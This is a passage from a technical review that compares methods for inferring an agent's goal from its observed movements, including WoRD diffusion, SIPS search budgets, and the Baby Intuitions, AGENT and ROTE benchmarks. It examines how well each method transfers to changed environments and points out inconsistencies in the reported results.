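3. Repeat this to get 50 paths per goal, and score each path by how closely its first part matches the observations.
4. Average the scores for each goal, multiply by the prior, and rescale to get the posterior.
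5. When a new observation arrives, add some noise to the previous path and remove it again in 20 steps instead of 100. Then score the new paths as before.

The score of a path is exp(−½ Σ d²/σ²), where d is the distance between an observed position and the corresponding position on the path, σ is the size of the observation error, and the sum is over all observations so far.

The method scores a candidate goal by how well the finished path fits the observations. If the agent has turned left and the goal is on the right, the network bends the path to the right while the steering bends it to the left. The resulting path fits the observations poorly, so the goal gets a low score.

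The steering therefore has to be neither too weak nor too strong. In a test with two goals, accuracy was about 93% at the standard strength, 49.1% with no steering and 58.7% at five times the standard strength. Accuracy probably falls when steering is very strong because the paths then fit the observations under either goal, so the scores no longer distinguish the goals.

### A missing importance weight

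WoRD steers the paths toward the observations, so they don't come from the learned distribution of paths to that goal, and the average in step 4 is a biased estimate of the likelihood. An importance weight should correct for this, as with any other proposal distribution, but Anschel and Keren don't include one.

Suppose half of all paths to A turn left at an obstacle, but only one in 20 paths to B does. If the agent turns left and the priors are equal, the exact posterior for A is 0.91. If the steering made every sampled path to either goal turn left, all of them would match the observations, and the estimated posterior would be 0.5. In practice the steering is weaker than this, but WoRD's output is still not guaranteed to approach the exact posterior as the number of sampled paths grows, so its probabilities have to be judged by how well they perform.

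### Accuracy when the goal is ambiguous

Anschel and Keren tested WoRD on simulated robots, vehicles at three German roundabouts, and pedestrians at four German intersections. At a roundabout, vehicles heading for different exits follow the same curve for much of the way, so an observer should stay uncertain about a vehicle's exit until it turns off.

One baseline was a classifier that outputs goals directly, like a recognition network. Two others tracked the agent using a hand-written model of its movement. One of these used a Kalman filter, which describes the agent's state under each goal by a single bell curve, and the other used particles. The fourth baseline used the same diffusion network as WoRD but didn't steer the paths, and it restarted from pure noise after each observation. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first and how often it was confidently wrong,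 meaning it gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92.

| Method | Right: simulated robots, four goals | Right: vehicles | Right: pedestrians | Confidently wrong: vehicles | Confidently wrong: pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 58.7% | 53.1% | 31.4% | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Particle filter | 64.2% | 62.7% | 54.2% | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| Classifier | 67.8% | 63.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
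| Diffusion without steering | 70.4% | 64.9% | 58.6% | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| WoRD | 78.2% | 71.3% | 65.7% | 14.1% | 17.0% |

The simulated robots here had to get past several obstacles, so their early movements revealed little about their goals. In a simpler environment with three goals, where paths separate early, the classifier was more accurate than WoRD (88.4% vs. 84.6%).

WoRD and unsteered diffusion use the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of the inference procedure. In the simulation, WoRD's advantage of 7.8 percentage points is well outside the margins of error. For vehicles and pedestrians, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap.

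The rates of confident errors are hard to reconcile with the other results. Anschel and Keren define them as shares of all moments in the test paths. If WoRD gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92 in 14.1% of these moments, the true exit had a probability of at most 0.08 in each of them. The true exit's average probability in the worst 10% of moments would then also be at most 0.08, but they report 0.34. The classifier's rate of 48.4% is even higher than its total error rate of 36.6%. The rates may be shares of the confident predictions only. WoRD also had the best Brier score for vehicles, 0.22 compared with 0.32 for the classifier, so there is better evidence that WoRD leads than that the gap in confident errors is as large as reported.

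WoRD did better than a classifier and two filters. None of these baselines planned routes on a map and scored actions with a Boltzmann policy, so the results do not show how WoRD compares with inverse planning.

### Running time and changes to the list of goals

WoRD took 6.8 milliseconds per observation with two goals, 10.3 with three and 12.2 with four. The classifier took 2.7 milliseconds and the particle filter less than 2, while unsteered diffusion took between 111 and 199. WoRD's time rose by about 2.7 milliseconds per added goal, although Anschel and Keren describe it as insensitive to the number of goals. At that rate, 20 goals would take around 55 milliseconds. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor for the simulations, and a few hours for each split of the real-world data.

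Because the network takes the goal's coordinates as input, the observer can add goals without retraining, which the classifier can't do because it has a fixed output for each training goal. In the test with two goals, adding six irrelevant ones lowered WoRD's accuracy from 93% to 75% and its average confidence in its top choice from 0.91 to 0.60. The drop in confidence would have given the observer some warning that the results were less reliable.

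When Anschel and Keren removed the true goal from the list, WoRD gave one of the three wrong candidates a probability of 0.80 on average. This probability exceeded 0.9 in only 3% of episodes, compared with 38% for the particle filter and 100% for the Kalman filter. Anschel and Keren conclude that WoRD becomes uncertain when the true goal is missing, but 0.80 is high when every candidate is wrong, and an observer who relied on the posterior alone would often act on it.

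### Tests at locations outside the training data

WoRD's network receives no map, and Anschel and Keren assume that it is trained and used in the same environment. In the real-world tests, however, they tested it at each location after training it only on the others. This is harder than testing in the training environment, but WoRD still did better than the baselines at every location. Its accuracy for pedestrians ranged from 61.8% to 70.4% across the four intersections.

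The network had some indirect information about the layout of each new location. It received the coordinates of the candidate exits and the path so far, and the training locations were of the same kind, so a typical curve around one roundabout is a reasonable guess for another. Anschel and Keren conclude that WoRD needs no training data from a new site. It does need a list of candidate exits, which they obtained in these tests by grouping the end points of paths recorded at each location.

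These tests show that learned paths can transfer between similar places, but they don't include a changed obstacle at a familiar place. The network has no map, so if somebody closed one section of a roundabout's circular road, its input and predictions would stay the same until a vehicle started to take a different route. A planner with the updated map would predict the detour at once.

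## Do the approximations still predict well in changed environments?

How well a method copes with a new environment depends on what it computes again there and what it carries over from before.

| Method | Computed again in the new environment | Carried over | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | A full plan for every goal | The prior and β | Takes too long in a large environment |
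| Stored path costs | The whole table, with one planner run per goal | Nothing | An old table leads agents through new walls |
| Landmarks | The landmarks of every goal | The scoring rule | Ranks the goals but gives no action probabilities |
| Short searches, including SIPS | Searches from the agent's path | The search budget and the heuristic | The search stops before it finds an obstacle |
| Particle filter over goals | Plans and weights for the goals drawn | The proposal distribution | No particle contains the true goal |
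| Recognition network as the answer | One evaluation of the network | Everything learned from the training maps | Gives a wrong goal a high probability |
| Recognition network as a proposal | Plans for the proposed goals | The network's proposals | The network rarely proposes the true goal |
| Learned planner | One evaluation per goal and step | Routes learned from the training maps | Predicts a route that is no longer the best |
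| Language model as planner | Likelihoods from a new description | General knowledge and any fine-tuning | Overlooks distances and directions |
| Direct behavior model | One evaluation of the network | Past behavior | Repeats the old behavior |

Networks can handle some changes. Recognition networks trained on scenes with three cars still did better than ToMnet when a fourth car appeared, and WoRD did better than its baselines at intersections outside its training data. Prediction is harder when the same behavior indicates a different goal than it did in training.

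### Swapping the objects before or after the agent moves

Suppose a recognition network has learned from agents in the open corridor, with A always at the left end and B at the right. It receives the agent's steps but no map. After two steps to the left, it gives A a probability of 0.982, which is the correct posterior.

Now suppose somebody swaps the two objects and puts the agent back in the middle. The posterior for A is still correct, because A was on the left when the agent took its two steps. The observer only has to plan on the new map, and it predicts a step to the right with probability 0.867. The network never receives a map, but this doesn't affect the prediction because the observer has already finished using the network.

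If the objects swap places before the agent moves, two steps to the left lead toward B, and exact inference gives B a posterior of 0.982. The network's input is the same as before, so it still assigns 0.982 to A.

If the observer combines this wrong answer with a planner that has the correct map, the prediction is also wrong. The planner predicts that the agent will turn round and walk to A, so it gives another step to the left a probability of 0.133 instead of the correct 0.867. A planner with the old map would give 0.867, because the error in its map would cancel the network's error about the goal. Predicting the next action correctly is therefore weak evidence that the observer has found the right goal.

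Using the network only to propose goals doesn't reliably help. Each proposal has a 0.018 probability of being B, so ten proposals all miss B 83% of the time. The planner then evaluates only A, which gets a posterior of 1 however badly it explains the steps. When B is among the proposals, the planner's likelihoods give B the correct posterior of 0.982.

The observer can reduce the risk by drawing some proposals from the prior. If each proposal comes from the prior with probability 0.2 and from the network otherwise, it is B with probability

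0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.114

Ten proposals now miss B only 30% of the time. This works well here because there are only two goals. With 20 equally likely goals, and a network that never proposes the right one, the prior would supply it in only 1% of draws. Ten proposals would miss it 90% of the time. It would take about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of including it, so planning for all 20 goals would be simpler.

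The observer can use the likelihood, but not the importance weights, to detect that B is missing. Two steps to the left have a probability of 0.014 if the agent wants A, compared with 0.25 if it picks a direction at random each time. Since the best available goal makes the behavior less likely than random choice does, the observer should draw more goals from the prior.

### Search budgets in larger environments

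A method that searches the current map avoids these errors, but it still needs a search budget and a heuristic. If these were fitted to behavior in a small environment, they may not suit a larger one.

In the blocked corridor, with the usual average budget of 38 states, only 2.6% of SIPS searches for A lead left toward the wall. Suppose the corridor were about ten times as long, with each object 50 squares from the agent and 48 free squares between the agent and the wall. The heuristic would still favor the squares on the left, so the search would explore the agent's own square and those 48 before any on the right. The plan would lead left whenever the budget was between 2 and 49 states, which happens in 72% of searches.

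The same settings therefore describe an agent that rarely misses the wall in the short corridor and usually misses it in the long one. If the agent actually knows about the wall and steps right, toward the side passage, the observer's posterior for A is 0.49 in the short corridor, close to the correct 0.5, but only 0.21 in the long corridor.

Raising the average budget to 380 would bring the share of searches that lead left back to about 3%. But the observer can't learn whether to raise it by watching agents in the short corridor, because a budget that stays at 38 and one that grows with the corridor's length predict the same behavior there. The observer has to watch agents in corridors of different lengths. It's even less clear how a budget should grow when the environment gains objects instead of squares.

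The choice of heuristic can also matter more in a changed environment. A heuristic that ignores doors does little harm in a maze with a single door near the goal, but in a maze with many doors it can lead short searches into repeated dead ends. An observer who assumes this heuristic will expect more mistakes in the second maze, whether or not real agents make them. The SIPS mismatch tests showed that assuming the wrong budget can substantially lower accuracy, but they changed the agent and kept the environments the same.

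### Infants, objects and places

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tested neural networks on a task much like the swapped corridor. In eight videos, an agent on a small grid goes to the same one of two objects, which is always in about the same place. Then the objects swap places. In one test video, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the other, it goes to the usual place, where the other object now is. A model gets the pair right if it rates the trip to the other object as less expected.

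The task is based on a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants aged five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball instead of a bear. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the bear, even though it moved in the same direction as before.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on 80% of their 28,000 training episodes. One network predicted the next video frame and two predicted the agent's actions. The training episodes covered navigation and preferences separately, so the networks had to combine the two in the test. Random answers would be right 50% of the time, but one of the action-predicting networks scored only 26.3% because it had learned to predict that the agent would go to the usual place. The other two networks scored 48.3% and 47.6%, mostly because they predicted that the agent would go to whichever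 object was closer.

A year later, a Bayesian planner solved the same task almost perfectly. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) modeled an agent with lasting preferences among objects and a Boltzmann policy, and inferred the preferences and β from the eight videos. Suppose the model starts as if the agent had already chosen each object once. After eight choices of the blue object, it predicts that the agent will choose blue again with probability 9/10. The planner then finds a route to the blue object wherever it is.

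The model measures surprise partly by how much the goal posterior changes during the test video. If the agent goes to the blue object, the probability that blue is the goal rises from 0.9 to nearly 1. If the agent goes to the red object, that probability falls from 0.9 to nearly 0. Surprise also depends on how much the estimate of β changes and how improbable the observed movements are.

The table shows the percentage of video pairs that each method ranked correctly. The last column gives the range for the three networks of Gandhi and colleagues.

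| What the model has to expect | Bayesian planner | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its usual object after a swap | 99.7 | 26.3–48.3 |
| A new agent may have different preferences | 99.2 | 48.2–50.3 |
| The agent may choose the other object if its usual one is walled in | 99.7 | 74.0–81.6 |
| The agent takes the new shortest path when a barrier moves or disappears | 94.9 | 92.8–99.2 |
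| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 99.7 | 47.1–62.9 |

The networks did well when a barrier moved, the same kind of change as building a wall in the corridor. Their training included many routes around barriers. They failed to infer which object the agent would go to or whether it needed a key. The planner doesn't need separate training for the key, because the most efficient plan includes fetching it only when the barrier is in the way.

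But the planner's score on the swap also depends on its prior. Since the preferred object was always in about the same place, the eight videos fit a preference for the object and a preference for the place about equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed only objects as goals, so their model could not make the network's mistake. This assumption matches how infants interpret such scenes, but it would lead to wrong predictions for an agent that preferred a place.

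The planner also had easier input than the networks that predicted actions and frames. The networks had to learn from video, while the planner received the exact position of everything on the grid and a hand-written description of how walls, keys and locks work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also included a rule that agents give up on unreachable objects, which is one of the behaviors the benchmark tests. They call this design work the main limitation of their approach and expect it to become harder in more realistic environments. The benchmark therefore supports carrying goals over to a new scene, but only on grids small enough that planning is easy.

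### Kinds of scene that were missing from training

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, excluded whole kinds of scene from training and then tested on them. Their benchmark consists of 3D animations in which a simple shape moves past walls, ramps, gaps, doors and bridges to reach an object. It has four scenarios, each with two to five types of trial:

- An agent's preferred object may be in a new place or behind a different obstacle.
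- An agent that took a detour should take a shorter path once the obstacle has gone.
- An agent jumps or swerves behind a screen, and the screen then falls to reveal what was there.
- An agent shows how much effort each of two objects is worth to it, and then has to choose between them.

As in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the model is first shown the agent's usual behavior and then has to rate an unexpected video as more surprising than an expected one. There were 1,920 training trials and 960 test trials.

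The Bayesian planner, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator and estimates the agent's reward for each object and how much effort different movements take. It then predicts a path using RRT*, a planner that connects randomly chosen positions and keeps improving the route. The surprise rating is the average distance between the predicted and observed paths. The competing network, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents the agent, the objects and the obstacles as a graph.

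| Test | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| Training included every type of trial | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One type of trial missing from training | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| One scenario missing from training | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Individual people scored 0.91 on average. The network was about as accurate as a person when the test resembled its training. When the test differed, the network's accuracy fell sharply, while the planner's hardly changed.

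One type of trial pairs a possible route to the object with a path through a wall. When this type was missing from training, ToMnet-G ranked only 5% of pairs correctly, so it almost always rated the path through the wall as less surprising. BIPaCK ranked all of them correctly, because its physics simulator doesn't let agents pass through walls.

ToMnet-G also relied on shortcuts when it was trained on every type of trial. It scored 1.0 on two types of preference trial in which the agent always moves away from the harder obstacle at test. It scored 0.57 and 0.67 on the two types in which the obstacles are equally hard. According to Shu and colleagues, the network was using the obstacle as a cue instead of reasoning about the agent's preference.

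BIPaCK also made errors when its fitted settings didn't suit a new scene. In trials where a smaller wall replaced a large one, its accuracy was 0.85 with full training, 0.80 when training left out that trial type and 0.75 when it left out the whole scenario. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around the wall instead of jumping over it, because it had learned the wrong cost for jumping. As with the search budget in the long corridor, the planner combined the new map with an assumption about the agent that came from other scenes. Watching the particular agent partly corrected the error, and without that step accuracy in these cases would have been a further 10 to 15% lower.

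These results are more convincing than many comparisons of this kind because Shu and colleagues generated the test animations with hand-written movement rules and a different physics simulator, not with the planner. However, both methods received the exact positions of the objects in the main tests, and BIPaCK also had the basic laws of physics built in. The scenes contained only one agent, one or two goal objects and a few obstacles, so the benchmark shows little about planning in large environments.

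The networks in both benchmarks date from 2021 and learned only from the benchmarks' own episodes. Shu and colleagues expected that training on a wider range of physical scenes would help, so later networks could score higher.

### Programs instead of goals

An observer can also carry over a program that describes the agent's behavior. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, do this with a method called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables):

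1. A language model reads the observed states and actions and writes several Python programs that could have produced them, for instance 30.
2. Each program gets a weight based on how well it predicts the observed actions. The action it predicts has a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally.
3. Programs that predict badly are dropped, and the language model writes new ones.
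4. To predict the next action, the computer runs the most probable programs on the current state and averages their answers, weighted by their posteriors.

If there are six actions and ε is 0.1, a correctly predicted action has a likelihood of 0.9 and each of the other five has 0.02. After 20 steps, a program with two wrong predictions is then about 2,000 times less probable than one with none, assuming equal priors. The particle filter in step 3 helped most when ROTE had few programs. With more programs, the variety in the language model's first attempts was usually enough.

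Jha and colleagues argue that much everyday behavior follows scripts. When a pedestrian steps into a crosswalk, a driver can predict what happens next without knowing where the pedestrian is going. A script also needs less computation than a search through possible goals and beliefs, both for the person who follows it and for an observer. Jha and colleagues also appeal to a result in the theory of induction, which favors the shortest program that reproduces the data.

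The transfer test used Construction, the grid world with colored blocks. An agent followed one of ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner. The observer watched it for 20 steps, then saw the same agent in a different environment and had to predict its next ten actions. ROTE kept its programs and their weights from the original environment.

ROTE was significantly more accurate than all three baselines: behavior cloning (a network trained to copy actions), Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. ROTE's accuracy was lower than in the original environment. Jha and colleagues present these results in a chart without exact values, but their appendix gives accuracies for the original environments. The table shows each method's best result across three small language models, with random guessing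 for comparison.

| Method | Scripted agents, ten actions ahead | People, ten actions ahead | Agents run by a language model, one action ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Language model alone | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

ROTE does most of its computation at the start. It was slower than behavior cloning and direct prompting for a single prediction, but its total time grew far more slowly as the number of predictions rose to 30, because running a finished program takes little time. Jha and colleagues plot these times but don't list them. By a rough count, generating thirty programs of at most 2,000 tokens each takes up to 60,000 tokens, not counting rewrites, and later predictions take none. If AutoToM needed 14,400 tokens per prediction, as it did per question about household videos, it would have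 used more tokens than ROTE by the fifth prediction.

### What ROTE's results show about goals

ROTE's advantage over AutoToM is weak evidence that programs transfer better than goals. Even in the original environments, AutoToM was hardly better than random guessing. With two of the three language models, its accuracy was 0.000, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues had tested AutoToM with GPT-4o, which is much larger than these models. A fairer comparison would include an inverse planner that searches the grid directly, which is feasible in an environment this small.

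The choice of scripted agents also favors methods that model behavior as programs. Only three of the ten scripts use A* search, and most of the others are patrols or fixed cycles. A patrol has no destination, so an observer that considers only destinations would mispredict it in any environment. The test shows that an observer can still predict such behavior on a new map if it describes the behavior in terms of walls and blocks instead of particular squares.

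For an agent that does have a destination, transfer depends on what the program contains. In the original corridor, two steps to the left fit each of these programs equally well, but the programs predict different first steps from the middle after a change:

| Program | A and B swapped | Wall in front of A |
|---|---|---|
| Walk left until there is a wall, then turn back | Left | Left |
| Step in the direction of A | Right | Left |
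| Find the shortest route to A and follow it | Right | Right |

Only the last program predicts the detour through the side passage. It contains a goal and a planner, so using it on a new map requires running the planner, just as inverse planning does. Programs save this computation only when the agent's behavior doesn't depend on finding a route.

The tests with people gave similar results. Ten participants acted out the scripts, and 25 others tried to predict their actions. ROTE was as accurate as the human predictors overall and more accurate on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape. But people were much better at predicting some goal-directed behavior, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The human predictors had seen three earlier examples of the agent's behavior, which ROTE had not, and this may explain part of their advantage.

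In a summary of the paper (ICLR 2026), Jha and colleagues interpret the transfer result as a sign that programs capture "portable causal logic". This seems right for patrols, but the evidence is weaker for goals, because the reported result combines all ten scripts and doesn't show how well the three that use A* transferred.

### Agents run by language models

The last column of the accuracy table comes from Partnr, a simulated household where a language model controls a robot that helps a person with chores. The robot can't see everything in the home at once. ROTE only had to predict which of 19 tools, such as "Navigate" or "Pick", the robot would use next, and it was right 54% of the time. Predicting that the robot will navigate is easier than predicting where it will go, and doesn't require knowing its goal.

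For example, one program in the paper's appendix chooses the "Explore" tool whenever it is available, whatever the chore is. Such a program can predict many actions correctly without representing what the robot is trying to achieve. The test also measured predictions of the next action in the same episode, so it does not show whether the programs would work in another home.

Jha and colleagues concede that scripts suit this setting less well. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may be better in partly observed environments, where an agent has to respond to things it didn't expect. Their evidence is mixed. When they required the programs to follow a strict set of states and transitions, accuracy with their main language model fell from 0.54 to 0.44. With another language model it rose from 0.44 to 0.51, although the margins of error were wide.

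*RevengeBench*, a 2026 benchmark, goes further in one respect by letting the observer set up situations to see how the player responds. The players are 75 programs that language models wrote for five games. The observer watches a hidden program play and tries to reconstruct it as code. In Partnr a language model chooses the robot's actions during the task, whereas in *RevengeBench* language models write the programs before play begins.

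Experiments of this kind can distinguish explanations that are equally probable under ordinary observation, such as "the agent wants A" and "the agent wants the left end" in the original corridor. If the observer swaps A and B and puts the agent back in the middle, one step left raises the probability of "the left end" from 0.5 to 0.881, and a second raises it to 0.982. The observer needs only one new plan for each explanation, and learns which goal to carry over before relying on it.
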